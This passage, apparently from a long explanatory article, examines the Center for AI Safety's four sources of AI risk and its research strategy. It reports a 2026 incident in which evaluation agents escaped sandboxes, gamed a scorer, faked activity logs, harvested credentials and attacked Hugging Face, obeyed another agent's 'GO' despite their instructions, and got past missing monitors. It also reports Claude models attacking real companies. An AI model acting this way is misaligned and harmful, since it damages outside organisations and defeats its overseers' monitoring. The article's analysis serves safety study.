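Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the aim as stealing test solutions. The account from Wijk and colleagues is probably more reliable, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. But the investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation (an unreleased research model accounted for the rest), and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

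### The four mechanisms, then and now

Proxy gaming means scoring well on a stand-in for the developer's goal. Developers can seldom measure their true goal, so they reward something measurable that usually goes with it, and the system learns to earn the reward without achieving the goal. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. The program learned to keep circling three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

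The ExploitGym agents did something similar when they worked on the scorer instead of the tasks. The best evidence comes from the training before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent broke through the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over that training run, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced them. This mechanism now has the firmest support of the four.

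Goal drift occurs when the goals of a system that started out with acceptable ones change. It might happen through what Hendrycks and colleagues call intrinsification, where a means becomes an end. People learn to want money because it buys things, and some keep wanting more when they have nothing left to buy. An AI system that regularly earns rewards after gaining some resource might likewise come to seek the resource for its own sake. In 2023 goal drift was the most speculative part of the argument, and its examples were human, such as the moral collapse of Germany under the Nazis.

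Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that agents might influence one another until the group had goals that nobody gave it. This is closer to what happened on the message board. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect access and information for the group, and others deliberately ruined their own runs to give it data about the scorer. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took that as permission.

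This evidence is weaker than it looks. The runs lasted a few days at most, so they do not show a lasting change in what the models pursue. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and it believes the unauthorized messages began as an extension of that training.

A capable AI system may seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because money, access and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues cited agents in a game of hide-and-seek that learned to build shelters without any direct reward for building, though this is far from seeking power over people.

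The 2026 agents came closer. They collected passwords and administrator rights because these might be useful to the group, whether or not their own tasks required them. Axios reported that between July 13 and July 19 they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. According to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Redwood Research described the agents as seeking a better score, with no longer-term scheme. But the independent investigation stopped at July 13, so OpenAI's account is the main evidence for why the agents broke into its network.

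Deception is especially dangerous because it would undermine efforts to monitor and correct AI systems. A system that could recognize a safety test might behave well until nobody was checking, or until it was too powerful to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues call this change in behavior a "treacherous turn." The examples they gave in 2023 were milder. CICERO, Meta's AI system for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, misled its allies by leaving out parts of its plans. A robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which only made it look as if it had grasped the ball.

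In the Hugging Face incident, agents developed tools that made their activity logs show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones they spotted were all small, obvious tests, though they might have missed subtler fakes. The fakes were meant for the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Although this was not a treacherous turn, a method for faking logs would work just as well on a human reader.

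### Do models have values of their own?

The agents' conduct makes sense as the pursuit of a test score. Researchers at the Center have also tried to measure whether models have general values that nobody chose. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and had each model pick the one it preferred by answering "A" or "B." They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

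They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favors it, using this formula:

P(model picks *x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in GELU. If *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick *x* about 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model acts as if it had a single consistent ranking.

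Larger models fit the formula better and contradicted themselves less. Random answers would produce circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in a quarter of all such triples. The largest models did so in fewer than 1%. When they answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their values changed. The researchers stressed that this opposition did not mean the models would resist a change.

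A moderate error in the utilities can double or halve the figure of ten lives. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, with a different *a* and *b* for each country. If, for example, *a* is 0.5 for the United States and one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than one American life, the exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten American lives per Japanese life. If the gap were 0.8, the rate would be about five.

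Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether such preferences are stable. They gave five leading models questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answers. This often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also reported that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say that it was indifferent. A forced choice cannot distinguish a slight but steady lean from a strong conviction, because a model with either will choose the same option every time.

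Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found the rankings easier to reproduce, but could not show that they motivate the models. The utilities they fitted to seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write texts such as essays and grant abstracts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked high beat texts written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since asking them directly to try hard improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

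Writing quality is only one kind of behavior, and a model's ranking might still matter when it faces the kind of choice the questions describe. But the exchange rates are poor evidence of what a model would do in the world. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce models' numerical estimates of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for something. The study did not test the models' own values, but exchange rates depend on the same sort of numerical consistency.

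### How the company's defenses failed

The Hugging Face attack also needed a series of failures by OpenAI, and they fit the Swiss cheese model closely. The thousands of sandboxes all relied on one software server that could itself reach the internet, so they were not independent barriers. A flaw in that server let agents escape their sandboxes and find one another. Agents that later broke into OpenAI's systems could read credentials for its security monitoring tool, so the failure of one layer put another at risk.

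Other layers of defense were missing. OpenAI already used monitors to scan models' chains of thought during many of its training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is for the monitors as they stood in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so it may overstate how well the July versions would have worked. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

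Staff also had warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led on-call staff to agents using the board, but the staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents' traffic crashed the software server on July 4. Engineers rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders of the response did not know what the board was for. The tests resumed, and by July 8 agents had built a new board.

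OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

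The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The models' responses differed:

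- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of company data. It recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had written that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
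- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. That is fair about the open connection, since the models did not break out of anything. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a system it had identified as real. Nolan reported that by September Anthropic was also describing "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, and that both companies had paused some training.

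Better conduct by the models or better containment by the companies could have prevented most of the harm, but containment is easier to rely on. Some OpenAI agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to join, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part. The few that refused could not protect Hugging Face from the rest, while a sealed connection would have stopped all of them.

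## What the four-way division implies and where it is disputed

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Complete success would remove most of the danger of rogue AI but leave much of the danger from the other three sources, because a system that obeys its user perfectly will also obey a terrorist. Hendrycks and Mazeika made this point in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a year before the four-way scheme appeared. They wrote that even if researchers solve alignment and the superpowers agree not to build destructive AI, one malevolent group could still do great harm, and it might obtain a powerful system by copying files.

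Alignment is still necessary for anyone who builds highly capable agents, because a law can stop a company from building a system that nobody knows how to control but can't provide a way to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a mixture of social and technical measures can address the other three sources of risk, but that controlling AI is "an inherent problem with this technology" and needs a larger share of technical work.

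Developers also have to apply a working method to the systems that need it. Suppose researchers find one that never fails, and each of five leading developers independently has a 90% chance of applying it properly. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A race or a poor safety culture lowers each developer's chance. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the rush to deploy first could keep developers from implementing a known solution properly.

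Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has instead helped alignment, because pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. This is probably right about ordinary use, where customers notice when a model ignores their instructions. They are much less likely to notice that a model would behave differently if it had more power or thought nobody was checking.

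The other three sources matter more the lower the total risk has to be. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI development to go slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, and their example of negligible is under 0.001% per century. Hendrycks and Mazeika express reliability in "nines":

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that nothing goes wrong. A *p* of 90% is one nine and a *p* of 99.99% is four. The 2023 target requires five. The total risk cannot be smaller than its largest part, so each of the four sources would have to fall below 0.001%. If alignment research eliminated rogue AI but malicious use still carried a 1% risk, the world would have two nines at best.

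### How hard and how likely

The Center's researchers wrote more cautiously in 2022 than in 2023. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that people often thought existential risk from AI unlikely. They cited some estimates that put the risk over the next century in the single-digit percentages, and they called their own list of hazards "speculative." A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to control highly advanced AI and that existing methods were already proving inadequate.

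Their case for worrying about power-seeking rests on three premises, which they call plausible but not certain:

1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look good enough to deploy.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

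Only the third premise is about what AI systems do. The others are partly about what companies and governments will accept, so even the argument for rogue AI depends on competition.

Hendrycks's personal estimate was much higher than the figures in the 2022 paper. In 2023 he said that his "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The quotation gives no reason for the rise. If the earlier figure is right, Hendrycks was already more worried than the 2022 paper suggested.

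In the same year, Time reported Hendrycks's prediction that an international arms race over AI, if one began, would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. He thought military competition was more dangerous than competition between companies, which he called "potentially a bit of a distraction."

Taken literally, the two estimates imply that preventing an arms race would not reduce the risk of catastrophe, though Hendrycks clearly thinks it would. If *r* is the chance of an arms race and *q* is the chance of catastrophe without one, the total risk is 0.8*r* + *q*(1 − *r*), which can exceed 80% only if *q* does too. He was probably using round numbers, or his p(doom) included outcomes that leave most people alive. The figures show that he was very worried in 2023, but they are too imprecise for calculation.

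### From eight hazards to four sources

The 2022 paper listed eight hazards, most of which reappear in the 2023 scheme. Neither paper compares the two lists, so the pairings in the table are approximate.

| Hazard in 2022 | The worry | Closest match in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | People build AI weapons or automate nuclear retaliation | Malicious use, AI race |
| Enfeeblement | People delegate so much that they can no longer govern themselves | AI race |
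| Eroded epistemics | Disinformation and persuasive AI damage collective judgment | Malicious use |
| Proxy misspecification | A system pursues a flawed, measurable objective to an extreme | Rogue AI |
| Value lock-in | The values of one powerful group become permanent | Malicious use |
| Emergent functionality | Unexpected abilities or goals appear | Rogue AI |
| Deception | A system misleads its monitors | Rogue AI |
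| Power-seeking | A system gathers power because power helps with most goals | Rogue AI |

Half of the 2022 paper's hazards fall under rogue AI, and none fall under organizational failure. The paper treated organizations and competition as background conditions that make any hazard more likely. These conditions included safety culture, pressure to be productive and the resources of safety teams.

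Another passage in the 2022 paper is a closer precursor to the 2023 scheme. It sorts risks by scope into those of a single AI system, the organization that operates it, and the wider society. These correspond roughly to rogue AI, organizational risk and the AI race. The approach draws partly on a 2001 US Defense Department review.

The 2023 version is more practical because most of its headings cover risks that particular people could reduce. Legislators can regulate an AI race, and a company's board can fix its safety culture. But enfeeblement, which can happen without malicious use, an accident or a rogue AI, no longer has its own heading.

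### Sorting a mixed case

Hendrycks and colleagues allow that the four sources can overlap. In one of their examples, an intense race, a company's weak safety practices and the AI system itself all contribute to a loss of control. A research team at the company mistakes a gain in general capability for a gain in safety. The mistake speeds up development and increases the pressure on everyone, which leaves less time to work out how to control the next model. Eventually someone releases a system that nobody can control.

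The Hugging Face attack is hard to assign to just one of the four categories. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, but nobody there wanted them to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was not malicious use. Competition may have encouraged the company to resume testing soon after the server crashed, but that is a guess. Organizational failure fits well, given the missing monitors and the decision to carry on after an alert. Rogue AI fits too, because the agents pursued something nobody had asked for.

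In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call the four sources "proximate causes," which suggests classifying a catastrophe by the cause closest to the harm. By that rule the attack was a case of rogue AI. But better containment would have prevented it, so "organizational failure" is the more useful label for preventing another. Because the sources overlap, adding up separate risk estimates for each would also count some catastrophes more than once.

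Rogue AI also overlaps with the other sources because losing control of AI is an outcome as well as a cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists three ways people could irreversibly lose control of AI agents: technical failure, cutting corners and intentional malicious use. In the Center's terms, the second could result from the AI race or from organizational failings, and the third is malicious use.

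### Other ways of sorting the risks

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, avoids some of this difficulty by defining loss of control by its result, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report sorts risks into three broad groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable products and bias. Competition is not one of the groups, although the report says that it may partly determine how likely loss of control is.

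Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many such schemes and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. One of them, which divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, is close to the Center's. Another, by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts risks into six types according to who is accountable: diffusion of responsibility, AI with "bigger than expected" effects, AI with "worse than expected" effects, willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization.

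Sorting by accountability separates cases that the Center's scheme tends to combine. A criminal and a government that both use AI as a weapon need different responses, because police can arrest the criminal but not the government. Willful indifference would cover a company that knowingly sells a dangerous product, whether or not competitors are pressuring it. But Critch and Russell have no category for the AI system's own conduct, so a rogue AI would have to be classified by what its makers did wrong.

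Chin's own approach replaces the single label with a profile. It asks seven questions about each risk:

- **Intent:** did anyone mean to cause the harm?
- **Competency:** did the model succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted?
- **Entity:** did the risk come from humans, AI or both?
- **Polarity:** did one agent cause it, or several interacting?
- **Linearity:** did one step lead to the next, or did feedback and small faults combine?
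- **Reach:** did it harm people outside the activity?
- **Order:** was the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one?

On these questions, the Hugging Face attack was unintended, competent, driven by AI, multi-agent, nonlinear and harmful to outsiders. That describes the event better than "rogue AI" does and doesn't require choosing one cause. But none of the seven questions covers an AI race or a poor safety culture, which Chin deals with separately by tracing the steps from a hazard to an event to a consequence.

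The profiles also depend on judgment. Chin lists the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized," meaning the harm mostly stays with those directly involved. That seems wrong for a pathogen that spreads to strangers, and it suggests that seven questions leave more room for disagreement than four headings do. The Center's list is probably better for a general audience because people can remember it, but an investigator would learn more from Chin's questions.

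### Slow harm and present harm

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up over time. A scheme that illustrates each source with a disaster can easily miss the accumulative kind, because there would be no particular day when people lost control.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that concentrated power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation are already doing harm, and that AI could make each of them bad enough to end in a catastrophe. They warn that ignoring such harms could let society "drift into danger," and they argue for broad measures as well as research aimed directly at preventing extinction. They also say that people could give up power to AI systems that never sought it.

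Their scheme attributes that surrender mainly to competition. But people might also let AI make their decisions because AI is convenient and usually right, even without pressure from rivals, and that doesn't fit well under any of the four sources. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a "passive" loss of control, but says researchers have paid more attention to the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. Chin lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk. Kasirzadeh's objection is therefore stronger against the Center's headings than against the text beneath them.

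A separate objection concerns present injustice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and economic harm. They object to the habit of defining safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. Both had given feedback on the 2023 paper, for which Hendrycks and colleagues thanked them.

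"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) answers the general complaint by arguing that society can deal with current and catastrophic risks at once, just as it researches several diseases at once. It adds that the two are linked, since AI surveillance today could lead to a permanent dictatorship later. As a reason not to wait, it cites a report for the US Defense Department which found that designers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in development.

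These are good reasons to work on catastrophes now, but they treat present harms mainly as early stages of something worse. If a biased system wrongly denies someone a loan, that person has a complaint even if the system never threatens anybody else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are writing about the whole field, and a single organization can reasonably specialize. But their argument applies to the Center more than to most specialists, because the Center aims to enlarge the field and influence what its new members work on.

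### The technical core

Some alignment researchers make the opposite objection, that listing loss of control as one of four sources of risk understates its importance. They argue that if nobody can control a system far more capable than people, careful organizations and an end to the AI race would delay a catastrophe but not prevent it.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on LessWrong, gives some idea of how serious the worry about misalignment is. Its author had argued in early 2024 that enlarging models could make them misaligned without any further training, and put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 5% to 10%. The author also saw a 10% to 15% chance that later training with rewards would accidentally favor a misaligned character. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 15% to 24%. Neither requires a terrorist or a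 reckless competitor. The essay adds that developers have since encountered models with unintended goals and found some ways to reduce the problem, but have not yet encountered the difficulties that are expected to make alignment hard.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this objection when they say that control needs more technical effort than the other sources. The rest of the disagreement is about what to do first. The harder control is, the more time researchers need, and a race leaves them less. Pessimists about alignment therefore have more reason than optimists to care about the race, which may be why Hendrycks could be so gloomy about the overall odds and still call competitive pressure the largest risk factor. The objection does count against any plan that relies on regulation and good management to make up for a missing technical solution.

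### Scenarios without probabilities

The 2023 paper describes many possible catastrophes without estimating how likely each is. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this as ordinary risk management, which means considering what could go wrong before it happens. They say that some scenarios are more likely than others and that some are mutually exclusive.

Precise odds would be hard to defend. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the chance that AI kills off humanity. Estimates also depend heavily on which outcome they cover. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in the same period.

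The same website argues for replacing any single p(doom) with several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society, because one high number can make a preventable disaster look inevitable. Hendrycks's estimate for an arms race is closer to this approach than his overall figure is, and it would be more useful alongside an estimate that assumes the race is avoided.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. They say the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. They also say that people may have no ability to cope after losing control of a powerful AI system, which makes the risk limitless in the formula. The formula reflects their refusal to accept even a small chance of extinction, but it cannot rank one route to extinction against another.

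A funder has to compare how much risk each source adds. Hendrycks told Time that competitive pressures are the largest risk factor, but neither that profile nor the 2023 paper estimates how much larger. If competitive pressures add ten times as much risk as anything else, most new money should go to treaties and regulation, but if they add only slightly more, the money might do more good in a neglected area of technical research.

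## Why the Center set out to persuade machine-learning researchers

Hendrycks has called competition the largest risk factor, but the Center began with technical research and the people who do it. He explained why in three works from around the time he founded it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research agenda for academics. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, then an undergraduate at Yale, wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of online posts for people who already worried about extinction. The same year, Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers on how to tell whether a project would reduce that risk.

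Put together, the argument has six steps:

1. Safety methods need years of testing, so work on them has to begin before the dangerous systems exist. Even in mathematics, a flawed proof of the four color theorem passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the mistake.
2. Cheap, proven methods are easier for companies in a race to adopt and for regulators to require.
3. Ordinary software engineering can't supply these methods, because nobody can correct a neural network the way a programmer corrects a line of code.
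4. Mathematical theory has not supplied them either. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has advanced mostly by trial and error.
5. Machine-learning researchers are very good at trial and error once they have a problem they can measure.
6. Many safety problems can take that form without speeding up AI in general.

If all six steps hold, they support the Center's strategy of turning safety worries into measurable problems. Steps 4 and 6 are the easiest to doubt. One reader of the posts disputed step 4, arguing that theorists had predicted some failures before engineers saw them and that safety might require theory even if performance suffered. Woodside replied that a proof of safety would be better than experiments if anyone could produce one, but that theory's poor record in deep learning made this unlikely.

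### How the field chooses its problems

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research, traces the field's preference for problems whose solutions can be scored to the 1980s. Earlier researchers had explored freely and relied on one another's judgment, and funders lost patience. The US government then steered the field toward tasks of military and commercial interest and used benchmarks to check progress. This history supports step 5 independently of Hendrycks and shows that a funder can redirect the field by changing what it measures.

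Researchers also have to publish, mainly at a few large conferences where anonymous reviewers decide what gets in. Their decisions are erratic. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected if papers had been accepted at random. A clear gain on a known benchmark is easier to defend to such reviewers than an argument about future risk.

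Hendrycks and Woodside added that many researchers care more about whether a problem is interesting than whether it is useful. Most were also optimistic about technology, and in 2022 many dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. The term "alignment" lacked the respectability of "robustness" and "reliability".

This explains the emphasis on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to weigh it alongside importance and neglectedness, and they count a problem as more tractable if people are already improving on a benchmark for it.

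### A few papers get most of the citations

Hendrycks and Woodside looked at 5,155 papers published in 2016 at twelve leading conferences. The top 1%, about 52 papers, had received 52.7% of the citations, while the bottom half had received 2.8%. One paper, on a training method called Adam, had received 11.6%.

Their explanation is that the factors behind good research multiply, so a researcher who lacks any one of time, drive, computing power, collaborators or taste in problems gets little from the others. A researcher 50% better than average on each of six factors would produce about eleven times as much as an average one (1.5⁶). Early success then brings better jobs and collaborators, which widens the gap.

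The few best researchers are hard to identify early. In the same data, among researchers who published their first lead-author paper at these conferences in 2015, the correlation between citations to their 2016–2017 papers and citations to their 2018–2020 papers was 0.55 (on a logarithmic scale), so early citations account for only about 30% of the variation in later ones. A funder who chose whom to support from early results would miss many of the best, which is a reason to bring in a lot of people and then support the ones who do well.

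Citations also measure influence on other researchers. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that a paper's influence can differ from its value, and a safety paper could receive thousands of citations without making any dangerous system safer.

### Four research areas and a formula for risk

The 2021 agenda divides safety research into four areas. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect them to their risk formula, here in its simpler form without the ability to cope:

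Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and its size depends on how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard harms them. For a chemical plant, using a less toxic chemical reduces the hazard, building far from a town reduces exposure, and wearing protective clothing reduces vulnerability.

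| Area | Aim | What it mainly lowers | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks and unusual events | Vulnerability | A self-driving car meets a stop sign held upside down by a traffic officer |
| Monitoring | Spot hazards before they do harm | Exposure | A model behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger |
| Alignment | Make the model itself less dangerous | Hazard | An agent gathers more power than its task needs |
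| Systemic safety | Improve the conditions around AI systems | All three | Attackers steal a model through ordinary software flaws |

Suppose a company's AI agents try to make 40 improper payments a year, averaging $5,000 each. The hazard is $200,000 a year. A monitor stops half the attempts, so exposure is 0.5. The rest go to a second AI system that approves payments, and the agents fool it 20% of the time, so vulnerability is 0.2. The expected loss is $200,000 × 0.5 × 0.2, or $20,000 a year.

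Halving the number of attempts through better alignment would cut the loss to $10,000. So would a monitor that missed half as many attempts, or an approval system that was half as easy to fool. All three together would cut it to $2,500. A company that improved only one of them would have to make it eight times better to get the same result.

The true loss could be higher because the safeguards may share a blind spot. A payment that the agent disguises well enough to get past the monitor may also fool the approval system.

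Hendrycks and Woodside rated twelve problems within the four areas from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Building agents that avoid power scored three for importance, and also three for neglectedness because only a handful of people were working on it. Transparency, the effort to understand what happens inside a model, scored three for importance but one for both neglectedness and tractability. They complained that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on transparency, with little solid to show for it.

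### Many partial defenses or one solution

Under the formula, it is better to work on several factors at once, and Hendrycks and Woodside wanted the field to do the same. They thought safety researchers had made a damaging bet by concentrating on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, while most of machine learning was moving to large networks trained on text and images. They compared a research field to an investor, who should never put all their money into the option with the highest expected return.

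The comparison is imperfect because an investor gives up some return to make the result less uncertain, while a field trying to prevent a catastrophe should care only about how much it lowers the probability. Spreading researchers across problems still makes sense if each line of work has diminishing returns, because the hundredth researcher on a popular problem probably adds less than the third on a neglected one. If a line of work is useful only once it is complete, concentrating effort on it could be right.

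The dispute with more pessimistic alignment researchers centers on that last possibility. They expect a system much smarter than people to find any flaw in its restraints, so a partial defense is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Woodside replied that defenders can use powerful AI too. Lawyers find loopholes in the tax code because it consists of precise rules, but loopholes in the law against murder are much harder to find because judges and juries interpret it with its purpose in mind. AI systems could similarly judge other AI systems by standards such as reasonableness.

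A strategy of many partial defenses fails, as does Hendrycks's proposed "Leviathan," if one system far outgrows the others or if the systems collude. The case for this strategy is therefore strongest if AI progress is fairly gradual and several developers stay close in capability.

### Why students and professors

Methods in machine learning go out of date quickly. Large pretrained language models made earlier techniques for processing text almost irrelevant, and computer vision had gone through a similar change a few years before. Hendrycks and Woodside asked what somebody worried about AI safety in 2009 could usefully have done. Few safety techniques from that time would have stayed useful, but datasets might have, and researchers would have. Someone who took up safety research in 2009 could have been a professor with students by 2022.

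Professors have this effect partly because doctoral students usually work on what their adviser has grants for. At the best American departments, the median student leads only about two papers at top conferences in five or six years, so a long speculative project could take up the start of a career. Supporting a student is cheap by the standards of AI. Hendrycks and Woodside put the cost at roughly $100,000 a year, so the median computer-science grant from the US National Science Foundation, about $500,000, would pay for most of one doctorate.

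The Center also wanted to persuade the field's leading researchers, since a small number of people will decide how the most advanced systems are built and tested. It did not expect money to persuade them. Many had chosen academic careers that paid less than industry, and they had little patience with warnings from people who had contributed nothing they recognized. Hendrycks and Woodside advised safety advocates to keep their "contribution to complaint ratio" high.

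This plan is slow. A student who started a doctorate in 2022 would finish in 2027 or 2028, and would need more time before supervising students of their own. The plan would help most if AI takes many years to become dangerous, but Hendrycks has often sounded as if it will happen sooner.

### The rule against capabilities externalities

Safety research can also improve a system's general abilities, a side effect called a capabilities externality. If thousands of new researchers caused such side effects, the Center's plan could make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want every safety project to report how much it improved both a safety score and general abilities. A project counts as safety progress only if it raises the safety score by more than the gain in general abilities alone would have.

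Two invented projects show how a researcher would use the rule. In the first, the researcher trains a language model on human ratings of its answers to make it more truthful. The researcher checks earlier models and finds that each extra point on a general knowledge test usually comes with half a point on the truthfulness test. The new training adds 12 points to general knowledge and 7 to truthfulness. The trend predicts a 6-point gain in truthfulness, so only 1 of the 7 points is a distinct gain for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect this sort of result because people who rate answers tend to prefer smarter models.

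The other project is about calibration, which means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer to 100 hard questions but gets only 60 right. The researcher leaves the model unchanged and adds a step that converts its "90%" to "60%" on questions like these. Users now know to check its answers. The model still gets 60 right, so its capability hasn't changed and the entire improvement counts under the rule.

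The choice of score can undo this. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Recalibration lowers the model's score from 0.33 to 0.24. But a more capable model that is right 90 times out of 100 and always claims 95% confidence scores about 0.09, even though it is overconfident. For this reason, Hendrycks and Woodside warn against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration.

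Some safety researchers argue that they need more capable models to study the dangers that matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that building more capable models for safety research might become worthwhile if that research ever gets stuck without them.

The rule also covers only what a researcher can measure. A better-calibrated model is easier to sell, which could speed up investment in AI. Hendrycks and Woodside admit that safety has commercial value, but consider the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Since developers in a race avoid safeguards that make a model worse, the ideal project leaves general capability almost unchanged.

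### Applying the rule to Hendrycks's own tests

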